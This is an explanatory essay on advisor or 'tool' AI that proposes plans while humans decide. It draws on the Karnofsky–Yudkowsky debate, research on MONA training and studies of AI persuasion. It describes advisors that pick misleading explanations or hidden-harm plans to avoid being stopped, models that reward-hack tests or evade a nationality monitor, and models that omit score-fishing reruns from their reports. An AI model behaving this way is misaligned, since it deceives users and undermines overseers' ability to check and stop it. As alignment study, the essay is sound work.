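# Advisor AI: Superintelligent Systems That Propose Plans While Humans Decide and Act

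## The proposal that an AI should only suggest plans

A health minister asks an AI system how to cut malaria in her country as far as possible over ten years on a fixed budget. The system predicts what each available programme would lead to and shows her the best one, with its expected costs and effects. She objects to part of the plan, asks for another version, and decides whether her ministry will carry it out. The system does not order bed nets or send instructions to anyone.

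Such a system is called an advisor AI, or advisor. It proposes plans but has no means of carrying them out. The minister is the user, the person who sets the goal, judges the plan and carries it out. An agent chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out itself. Given the same request and access to the ministry's accounts, an agent would start buying and spraying. Both kinds of system need a way to rank outcomes, usually a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. For the minister's request, the number might fall by one for each case of malaria.

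### The exchange of 2011 and 2012

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2011 and 2012 that people should build very capable AI that only suggests plans. He helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and had been looking into the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Karnofsky meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Its researchers expected such a machine to have a utility function and enough power to reshape the world to maximize it. They also expected almost any utility function to be disastrous unless its designers took great care, because the things people value are a tiny part of what is possible. Their answer was "Friendliness theory", the study of how to specify a utility function that a machine could maximize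 without ruining the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "friendly AI", had founded the institute, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had worked on Skype, supported it.

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) covers a call and the six weeks of email that followed it. On the call, Karnofsky said that if designers could make a computer calculate how the world would respond to different actions, they could also make it report the results and leave the acting to people. Tallinn worried about the calculation itself, since a powerful enough program might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check its answer. Karnofsky replied by email that prediction might develop as arithmetic had. Once people knew how to make computers do arithmetic, computers overtook humans very quickly by running procedures that people understood, without rewriting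 their own code. A day later he reduced the idea to two lines of code, one to predict the result of a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction.

Tallinn and Karnofsky did not reach agreement. In June, Tallinn put the chance below 10%, and probably below 1%, that the first AGI would be an advisor, have no harmful side effects, and never help anyone build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said these three claims were close to his own main intuitions, but that he was far more confident in them. He said the remaining disagreement had more to do with philosophy and guesses about human behaviour than with computer science.

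Karnofsky (2012) made the argument at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012 and named the design "tool-AGI". Yudkowsky (2012) answered in June with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* and called the design a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", though the two men meant different things by "oracle".

### Calculate, then report

In Karnofsky's definition, the program first calculates which action A would maximize some parameter P, using a data set D it already holds. It then summarizes the calculation for the user by describing A, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well. An agent does the same calculation and then executes A.

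The year before, he had written out the design in emails to Tallinn as the following pseudocode, a sketch of a program in near-English.

1. The program reads the user's request and builds a utility function from it. Karnofsky thought this called for about as much skill as a person has at understanding what a speaker wants.
2. It takes the first action from a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. It passes that action and the data to a prediction function, which returns the expected outcome. The data set is fixed too, and larger than any human could process.
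4. It applies the utility function to the predicted outcome and gets a number.
5. If the number beats the best so far, the program stores the action as the new leader. It then returns to step 2 for the next action, until the list runs out.
6. It reports the leading action through an interface like that of a route planner, which splits the action into its parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

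If f is the prediction function and U is the utility function, the loop finds the action *a* that maximizes U(f(*a*, D)). U has the same role here as P has in the later definition.

Suppose the minister's list has only three entries. The program predicts 40,000 cases over the decade with bed nets alone, 15,000 with nets and spraying, and 22,000 with nets and a vaccine, so the scores are −40,000, −15,000 and −22,000. The program starts with nets alone as the leading plan, replaces it with nets and spraying, and keeps that plan after checking nets and a vaccine. The report recommends nets and spraying and shows nets and a vaccine as the runner-up. If the minister then rules out spraying because it would harm fisheries, which she had not thought to mention, the program runs again on the shorter list and recommends nets and a vaccine. A programmer could turn this program into an agent just by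 replacing the last line with an instruction to carry out the leading plan.

Karnofsky believed that only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. When he asked Tallinn which part worried him, Tallinn named that function. Tallinn later wrote that because it had to contain all the intelligence of an AGI, every problem could be hidden inside it. Karnofsky saw the function as a formula that takes an action and some data and returns a forecast. People estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and he saw no reason why a computer doing the same should interfere with the world. His answer is fair if the prediction function is a fixed formula, but weaker if good predictions require the program to do its own research and write new software.

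### The case for the design

Much of the appeal of an advisor comes from the danger of the alternative, an AI that acts on its own. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the Singularity Institute had built an AGI with a utility function it believed to be Friendly, backed by a formal argument that it considered airtight and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the AGI on as an agent. The proof might contain a mistake, or it might rest on a wrong definition of safety, as often happens in cryptography (a comparison he took from a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai). The designers might capture their values correctly and discover too late that those values lead to a terrible result. The AGI's model of the world might have a flaw that shows up only after it has made large changes.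 The institute itself held that a small error in any of these places would probably be fatal, and nobody would have run an experiment first.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something, given that human values are complicated but only finitely so. The case for advisors needs only the weaker claim that complex plans usually fail when people cannot try them, look at the result and adjust, and that an advisor gives them a chance to do this before anything irreversible happens.

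Karnofsky modeled the alternative on Google Maps. As he understood it, the program compares several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings, send the route to a phone, or ignore it. He pictured an AGI that would work the same way. The user would state a goal and receive instructions, along with ways to view the intermediate and final results. The user could then add constraints or correct the goal, and ask again.

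This cycle was also his reply to a standard worry, raised by Tallinn, that a powerful machine may grant a wish as worded while destroying something the speaker forgot to mention. Karnofsky thought the worry applied well to a machine built to bring about an outcome. With an advisor, the forgotten item should appear in the report, much as a driver sees on the map that the route leads to the wrong town. This protection depends on the quality of the report, since the minister can object to the harm to fisheries only if the report mentions it.

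Karnofsky also argued that an advisor would have no motive to trick anyone. It computes which action would maximize P but does not try to make P high, so he called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything. It might misread a question and rank the wrong plan first, but it would not be trying to get that plan adopted. This argument depends on how the program produces its explanations. In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky specified that fixed procedures, not driven by a utility function, should print the plan and answer questions about it. The argument no longer applies if designers let the program choose explanations for their effect on the user.

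Karnofsky's intuition, which he held without high confidence, was that intelligence consists of considering possible actions and scoring them, both of which happen before any action. If programmers can separate those steps from execution in the code, they can build an advisor by writing instructions to communicate the results instead of instructions to act on them. He added that some routes to AGI, such as copying a human brain as a black box, might not allow this separation, but they would also give programmers nowhere to insert a carefully designed utility function. He wanted to hear of a route that allowed Friendliness theory to be applied but ruled out an advisor.

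Two of the objections Karnofsky had met concerned what the program would do before giving advice. The first was that a program must gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is itself a way of acting on the world. Karnofsky proposed keeping the program's data set fixed, perhaps with a few simple, pre-approved ways to fetch more. If the program found that more data would help, it would report what it would collect and why, and people would decide. They could later drop particular steps of this review, one domain at a time, once experience had shown that the proposals were sound. The second objection was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims. He thought people could run self-improvement for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of intelligence, and end with a new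 advisor.

An advisor might also help people build a safe agent, if they eventually want one. They could ask it how to do so, and Karnofsky expected the answers to make earlier work on Friendliness obsolete. They could also use it to test a utility function before giving it to an agent. In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky described a procedure that assumes someone has found an efficient approximation to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The program computes the best policy for a given utility function, prints it in readable form, and answers questions about what the policy would affect. People study the output and adjust the utility function until the policy looks safe and desirable. They then carry out the policy by other means, see how it goes, and repeat. They would consider automating more of the process only after many good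 rounds. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI can pursue only goals about its own sensory input, so it could not represent the goals people would want to test. Karnofsky replied that he had chosen AIXI for its precision and did not regard it as a promising path.

None of this protects the world from the user. In 2011 Karnofsky called the system he described "enormously dangerous" because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted, which he expected to include superweapons. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks. Tallinn had further concerns about how people would use it, including that they could turn an advisor into an agent with very little code.

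Karnofsky claimed that an advisor should be the "default picture" of AGI, since practically all existing software could run in this way. For example, Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well display its top answers with a score beside each. Yudkowsky pointed to software that acts without a human decision, such as a computer reallocating its memory, a car adjusting its fuel mix or a trading program placing orders. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), a LessWrong post, treats Karnofsky's claim as a forecast to test against later AI systems.

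Karnofsky himself lost confidence in the proposal. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled having thought that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about AI risk, and wrote that he no longer believed the experts had such a reason. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), a longer personal account, gives the technical grounds. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, seemed to make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large neural networks, seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers. He still saw some potential in the approach, but now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. These doubts concern whether developers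 can and will build advisors, not how safe an advisor would be, although a program that nobody can see into would also be harder for its user to check.

### Yudkowsky's four points

Three of the four points in Yudkowsky's reply concern the institute and its field. He argued that building a planning Oracle would take mostly the same skills as building a Friendly agent, that the idea was not obvious enough to make the institute negligent for not discussing it, and that the world needs full-time specialists to compare such designs. In the other point, his second, he argued that planning Oracles have hidden problems of their own, which become apparent when someone tries to replace a phrase like "describe the consequences to the user" with mathematics a machine could run.

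## How searching for and scoring plans can make advice manipulative

Karnofsky's pseudocode scores every possible action, which no computer could do for most real problems. Suppose the health minister's malaria plan consists only of deciding whether to spray in each of 20 districts. That gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible plans, which a computer could check. With 40 districts there are more than a trillion, and a plan that also covers timing, staff and suppliers has far more versions than any machine could check. The program has to search instead, looking at some plans and skipping most, so it needs a method for choosing which to look at.

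### The search method shapes the plan

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky made this point with Karnofsky's example, Google Maps. He would start building such a program with A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. A* keeps a set of partial routes. For each one, it adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance left, then extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the route it returns is the shortest. When A* is too slow, programmers can use weighted A*, which multiplies the estimate by a factor above 1 so that the search heads more directly for the goal. With a factor of 1.5, the program may return a route of 150 kilometres when the shortest is 100. The program can measure exactly the length of any route it examines, but which route it returns still depends on the details of the algorithm.

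His other example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but mathematicians needed about 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. In 1997 the computer scientist Richard Korf published a program that found shortest solutions for ten randomly scrambled cubes, none of which needed more than 18 moves. Yudkowsky therefore overstated the difficulty when he added that nobody can look at two positions and work out the smallest number of moves between them. But Korf's program still had to search at length, because it had only a lower limit on the number of moves left, and most planning problems offer nothing as reliable. Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds that the answer to a hard problem will reflect both the goal and whatever the algorithm can easily invent.

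People found 20-move solutions to the Cube by studying the puzzle's structure and writing programs that search better, not by relying on the planning ability they were born with. Yudkowsky argued that a planner able to beat humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code too.

Yudkowsky counted four "magical" parts in the design, meaning parts whose workings nobody had yet specified. One determines what the user wants, one models the world, one finds good plans without trying every possible plan, and one explains the result. Karnofsky had regarded only prediction as unsolved.

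### How much of the choosing the advisor does

Optimization power is how strongly a process narrows many possibilities to a few that rank high on some measure. We can count it in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. If the advisor reduces the 1,048,576 plans for 20 districts to a shortlist of 4, it has divided the number by 262,144, or 2¹⁸, which is 18 bits of selection. The minister adds 2 more bits when she picks one of the 4.

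The number of bits measures how strongly the search selected among plans, not whether the selected plans are harmful. If the score captures what the minister cares about, the 18 bits of selection help her and save her from reading a million plans. If the score leaves out fisheries, all 4 plans may damage them, because the search had no reason to avoid plans that reduce malaria by harming fisheries. The count also understates the value of her veto. Adding "none of these" to the shortlist gives her five options, or about 2.3 bits, but that option may be all that prevents a disaster. To use it well, she has to know that something is wrong with the plans, and much of what she knows about them comes from the advisor's explanation.

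### Two ways to score the same plan

Suppose the advisor is now comparing two plans. Plan A is worth 80 points if the minister carries it out. Plan B is worth 100, but it does harm that the score omits. A plan she rejects is worth nothing. The advisor can explain either plan honestly or misleadingly. The minister has a 90% chance of accepting either plan after a misleading explanation. After an honest one, she has a 50% chance of accepting A but only a 5% chance of accepting B, because the explanation reveals the harm. These invented numbers show how much the advice depends on the scoring rule, the quantity by which the advisor ranks plans or explanations.

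| Plan and explanation | Chance she accepts | Value if she carries it out | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| A, misleading | 0.9 | 80 | 72 |
| B, honest | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| B, misleading | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |

An advisor that ranks plans by "value if she carries it out" mistakenly puts B first. But B scores 100 whether the explanation is honest or misleading, so the advisor gains nothing by misleading her, and she will almost certainly reject B if she gets an honest report. An advisor that ranks by "value of showing it" multiplies the plan's value by the chance that she accepts it, and the misleading version of B scores highest, at 90. Under this rule the misleading version of A also outscores the honest one, so the advisor would manipulate her even if A were the only plan available.

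Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an article from an online reference on AI alignment, writes the two rules as expected values. With E[U | do(π), HumansObeyPlan], the program calculates the expected utility U of outputting plan π, assuming that people follow it. E[U | do(π)] omits that assumption, so the calculation covers everything that outputting the plan leads to, including whether people obey. A developer who only restricts an ordinary agent to a text screen gets the version without the assumption. The agent then acts on the world through text, and the people reading it are part of the environment it optimizes.

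Ignoring the user's reaction is also a problem, because an advisor that keeps recommending plans like B is not much use. Vladimir Nesov commented on Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012), a LessWrong post about Karnofsky's proposal, that taking people's receptiveness into account might lead the system to deceive them. He added that it might also make the plans more reasonable, because a plan to kill everyone scores badly if the operators would refuse it. If only honest explanations are possible, the "value of showing it" rule in the table favors A over B by 40 to 5. The rule becomes a problem when the system is also free to choose how it explains each plan.

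### Scoring the explanation

Ranking by "value if she carries it out" leaves the honest and misleading explanations tied, so something else has to determine what the minister reads. Showing her the calculation is one option, but it soon stops helping. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. Yudkowsky expected that people would add understandability to the scoring rule after a dozen or so answers they had to take on faith.

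One such rule would reward the advisor for making the user's beliefs about the consequences accurate. Viliam_Bur, a LessWrong commenter, gave an example of how this could fail, which Yudkowsky simplified. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The advisor replies that the patient will unavoidably die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. The patient's belief is accurate only because the advice made it come true. Systems built only to answer questions have the same problem. Rewarding only good outcomes instead does not help, since the advisor might then say something false because believing it would lead the user to act in the way the advisor scores highest. Yudkowsky added that rewarding the advisor for the user's happiness sets it up to talk people into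 taking drugs.

Armstrong examined a rule that counts a summary as good if people in the future would agree that it was. Depending on how the designers define agreement, a plan to kill everyone, summarized as "cure all humans", could score highest. So could a plan that damages people's brains, or one that turns the advisor into an agent that rewires everyone to approve of the summary. He thought any rule based on how people react would be open to such plans. An "objective" definition of a good summary has a different weakness, because the advisor may sacrifice anything the designers forget to include, such as human autonomy, without mentioning it.

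He also didn't think people could fix the rule by comparing sample summaries, since they wouldn't know what the summaries left out. They could train the advisor on toy problems where they know the full answer, but good summaries of toy problems would not guarantee good summaries of plans that affect the whole future. He could offer only spot checks, which he considered a weak safeguard but better than releasing an agent. His argument is persuasive for plans that nobody can examine independently, but less so for a malaria plan, because epidemiologists can compare the summary with the full plan.

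### Approval given in advance

A plan can change the people who later judge it, so another option is to score plans by what an overseer thinks of them before anyone acts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a version of this in 2014, which he called "approval-directed agents". In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues turned a similar idea into a training method for AI systems and tested it.

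Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a system for an action and for everything that follows from it. This can teach the system reward hacking, a sequence of steps that earns high reward in a way the designers would reject. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") trains each step only on that step's own reward, r<sub>I</sub> + r<sub>A</sub>, where r<sub>I</sub> is the immediate reward and r<sub>A</sub> is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer must look ahead and judge whether the step seems sensible without seeing how it turned out.

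In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered very little, and for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. Under MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on tests the researchers had held back.

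Their loan experiment is closer to an advisor's report. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and the monitor rarely caught it. The MONA model did not learn this. However, the hints returned when the researchers based approval on the results of giving the summary to a fixed decision-making model, instead of on the overseer's judgement. Approval then depended on what the reader did with the summary, so the model again had an incentive to steer the reader.

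A third experiment used a simple grid game in which the system should push one block into a hole, but can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), using data released with the original work, reports that the system cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA training, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures depend on an overseer with perfect foresight. When Heath instead used approval from a small model trained on examples, the best run still had no cheating, but the system did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These pilot runs were very short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and a system that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat.

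MONA helps with reward hacks that take several steps, but a misleading explanation takes only one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and that the system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. They add that letting the system argue for an action before the overseer rates it can make one-step hacks more likely. An advisor's job is to make such arguments, since it explains each plan before someone judges it. If the minister's overseers read only the advisor's account, they would probably approve the misleading version of B just as she would, so they need their own information about the plan.

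Requiring approval in advance also excludes plans that succeed for reasons no overseer could foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have great difficulty producing such a move. They see the risks from current systems as limited, so they don't recommend the method for them and intend it for much more capable ones.

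### Reports that maximize nothing

None of these scoring rules applies to Karnofsky's own design, in which fixed procedures print and explain the plan. He accepted that one could fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps, but said that no single quantity drives its behaviour. With a fixed procedure, the advisor in the malaria example could not choose between an honest and a misleading explanation.

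A commenter under Armstrong's post repeated Karnofsky's point that such a program does not try to raise P, the score it ranks plans by. Nesov replied that what matters is what P measures. If P depends on how people respond when they see the plan, the effects of showing it count towards the score. A fixed display would not solve this by itself, because the search could still favour plans whose flaws the display happens to hide. Karnofsky's point holds only if the display is fixed and P does not depend on the user's reaction.

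It also requires a display that people can understand, which became the main subject of the exchange about AIXI in the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Yudkowsky argued that nobody could read AIXI's plans. AIXI predicts its input by combining all the programs that might produce it, so its designers don't know what its internal representations refer to. Its plans are just output signals. He thought a superhuman planner with readable thoughts was possible but would be hard to build, especially if its thoughts had to be translated without any reasoning about what people understand.

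He had a similar worry about asking the program what effect a plan would have. Every plan has an enormous number of effects, and a useful answer has to pick out the ones the user cares about. Suppose two plans would both get a grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program that does not know music is valuable may describe the two plans identically, even if no one intends to deceive.

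Karnofsky replied that software developers deal with such problems all the time. He could not understand a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the route map shows him what it predicts and roughly why. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a film recommendation contest, which blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to question. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways to see why it recommended a film, and neither pursued the point further. Yudkowsky did not think readability was hopeless, since his own plans for Friendly AI involved keeping parts of the system understandable to its programmers. He guessed that doing so might account for 30% of the total trouble, and might be where the plans failed.

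### Whether the danger lies in the plan or its execution

Even if the report is honest and the score ignores the user's reaction, the plan itself may be dangerous. One reason, given by Armstrong, is that the superintelligent AI is the most powerful resource available to the users, so plans that make more use of it will tend to score higher. The best-ranked plan might tell them to build an agent with the same goal, or might bring them back to the advisor for instructions at every stage.

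In September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked Yudkowsky about a system that only writes down plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to write. He said that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email. He suggested imagining a broken time machine that produces whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but anyone who followed its output could still help destroy the world.

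Ngo then proposed a planner that takes any situation, real or hypothetical, and any goal, and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. It would not be trying to achieve anything in its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that this made sense and would be noticeably less dangerous, though he doubted that training would reliably produce it. He also pointed out that if someone entered the real world as the hypothetical situation, the same program would produce dangerous plans for it. Ngo wondered whether training could remove the parts of a plan that work against the person carrying it out, perhaps by letting only the broad outline through.

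The retyped email example is convincing because the person typing doesn't know what the DNA sequence will do. A minister who reads that her staff will spray 20 named districts knows much more about what she is approving, and she can ask people outside the system what the spray does to fish.

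## What people can catch when they judge and carry out plans

The minister can reject a bad plan after reading the report, or her ministry can halt it once work has begun. Both depend on someone noticing the problem in time, which is much easier with some kinds of advice than with others.

### Advice that people can check for themselves

Users can check some advice without trusting its source. For example, an advisor could write a mathematical proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A mathematician who distrusted the advisor could run the checker, and would then only need to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted proved.

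Deep Blue's search tree is at the other extreme, because people cannot read it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an advisor says that a certain DNA sequence codes for a protein that cures cancer, and people cannot work out for themselves whether the protein would fold as predicted. They could make the protein in a laboratory and test it, so they would not have to rely entirely on trust in the advisor. But trials in patients take years and can miss a harm that nobody thought to measure.

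Most of the malaria plan falls between these cases. An accountant can check the budget in an afternoon, and after one rainy season the ministry will have some idea of whether spraying works. But it will have to wait ten years to check the forecast of 15,000 cases over the decade.

A user who cannot fully check a plan may still be able to pick the best of several suggestions. Zane, a LessWrong user, tested this on a small scale in *Deception Chess* (2023). Alex, a weak player, took advice from three stronger players during a game against a computer. Zane advised him honestly, while the other two, Adam and Aphyer, secretly wanted him to lose. Alex knew some of his advisors were lying, but not which ones. He won, and thought he had played better than he would have alone. He found it much easier to compare the positions that the suggested moves led to than to think of good moves himself. However,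 he misjudged which advisor was honest, giving a 70% probability that it was Aphyer.

Aphyer had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that he never had the chance. One warning he meant as a lie, that Alex's queen could get trapped, was true and may have saved the game. In a second game, with a wider gap in skill, a beginner lost after he ran short of time and followed a dishonest advisor's suggestion over the honest one's protests. He still identified both liars afterwards.

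Two amateur games are weak evidence, but they suggest that a person can choose well without knowing whom to trust, and may still choose badly after recognizing a liar. The second game is the better guide to what taking advice from a superintelligent system would be like. In that game, the honest advisor could rarely explain anything more than a move or two ahead, so the beginner heard competing general principles and had no way to choose between them.

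A commenter on Armstrong's post *Tools versus agents* suggested bridging such gaps with a chain of AI systems, in which people monitor a weaker system that monitors a stronger one. The minister would then have a second opinion on each plan. This would help if the monitor is honest and she can follow its objections, something the beginner could not do.

### How people respond to a convincing case

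Users who cannot check a plan may judge it by how convincing its explanation sounds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done paid research on them. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

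The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. An AI limited to human length and speed only tied with debaters the researchers had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation very closely predicted its effect, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants hardly noticed the difference, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had made things up (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

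These results are worrying for anyone who judges a plan by reading the advisor's case for it once. They are weaker evidence about a minister with expert staff and several months to decide, since the participants had 15 minutes and nothing depended on their answers. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A ministry could benefit from this decline by reviewing its decision after six months, unless it had signed a ten-year contract on the day of the briefing.

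Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested slanted advice more directly. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and an instruction to give only accurate information made the AI far less effective at promoting conspiracies. But corrections depend on someone else knowing the truth, and although people can look up the facts about a well-known conspiracy theory, they may not be able to do so for a new protein.

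Users also cannot tell from how convinced they feel whether a system set out to convince them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without being instructed to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points on average. The researchers detected no difference between its effect and that of an AI instructed to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covers 60 British policy positions on which earlier research had found AI persuasive. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all 60, while a label did little. But someone has to know about the intent to disclose it, and the developers of a manipulative advisor might well believe that it was honest.

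AI persuasion looks weaker outside the laboratory. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

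The researchers concluded that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. These findings are less reassuring about an advisor AI, which has its user's attention from the start. The minister asks for a recommendation and the reasons behind it, so her situation is closer to those openly persuasive conversations.

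People can also like advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 participants. Those making the decision chose how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how much they gave. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI instructed to raise money got people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than they gave after a neutral chat. Professional fundraisers raised the amount by about 7 pence. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that only the second AI was told to seek donations. If so, how well users resist advice depends partly on whether the advisor's scoring rule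 gives it a reason to persuade them.

### What the report leaves out

A user could check every sentence of an AI's answer and still not notice that the most useful advice is missing. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative research note, compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice its author hoped to see. In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks for help after the safety team sees signs that a new model might be deceptive and wants to pause development. The systems mostly gave long analyses of the strategic situation. They rarely mentioned biases that might affect the user's judgement or questioned how the user was making the decision.

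Reviewers can catch omissions if they can see more than the report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the reviewers accounted for its slower training, and Fable's achieved no real improvement.

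Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, but Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns and Fable's mentioned them only in passing. The reviewers discovered the reruns because they knew the field and could read the models' working records, where Fable had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". They still had to check every result, which removes some of the benefit of delegating the work. The minister's experts would need similar records from an advisor, and a superintelligent advisor might produce records they couldn't follow.

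### Stopping a plan partway

If a minister approves a bad plan, the people carrying it out may still notice that something is wrong. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagined a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, and so on until nobody is left. An agent could follow it to the end, but people would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop, even if the advisor had disguised the instructions.

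Armstrong concluded from this that an advisor that ranks plans by their actual results will give low scores to plans that people would abandon, because an abandoned plan does not achieve its goal. The plans with high scores will be those that nobody stops, most likely because nobody wants to until it is too late.

Suppose the advisor compares three ten-year malaria plans using a score that leaves out fisheries. The first plan visibly damages fisheries from the start, and each year there is a 30% chance that the ministry will abandon it, which would make it worthless. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. The second does the same damage, but nobody can see it until the plan is complete. The third is harmless but slightly less effective against malaria.

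| Plan | Value if completed | Chance nobody stops it | Value allowing for stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage visible from the start | 100 | 0.028 | 2.8 |
| Damage visible only at the end | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| No damage | 80 | 1 | 80 |

The ministry's ability to stop a plan protects people best when the advisor's score ignores it. If the score accounts for possible stops, the plan with hidden damage ranks first and the visibly damaging plan ranks last. If it doesn't, the two tie at 100 and the advisor might recommend either, but the ministry would probably halt the visibly damaging one.

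People are also happy to finish plans that are good, like the third one here, so Armstrong's argument does not make every popular plan suspicious. The danger arises when the score omits something important and the damage can stay hidden. The ministry can make such damage harder to hide by spraying a few districts first and asking the fisheries department to run its own surveys. These precautions would not help if the first step were irreversible, such as releasing mosquitoes that carry a gene designed to spread through the wild population.

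### Whether people stay between the advice and the action

None of these checks works if people stop making the decisions. In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Tallinn warned that someone could connect an advisor to a "master program", a trivial piece of code that queries the advisor for an action, carries it out, and repeats. He imagined one that repeatedly queries the advisor for the best data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Someone might create such a program on purpose, or a bug might produce one.

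Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects the two. He thought this was not easy to do and that no reasonable person would be tempted to try. He accepted that the code for a master program would probably be simple, but a program that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person. He believed that people let software act only once they are very confident it is safe.

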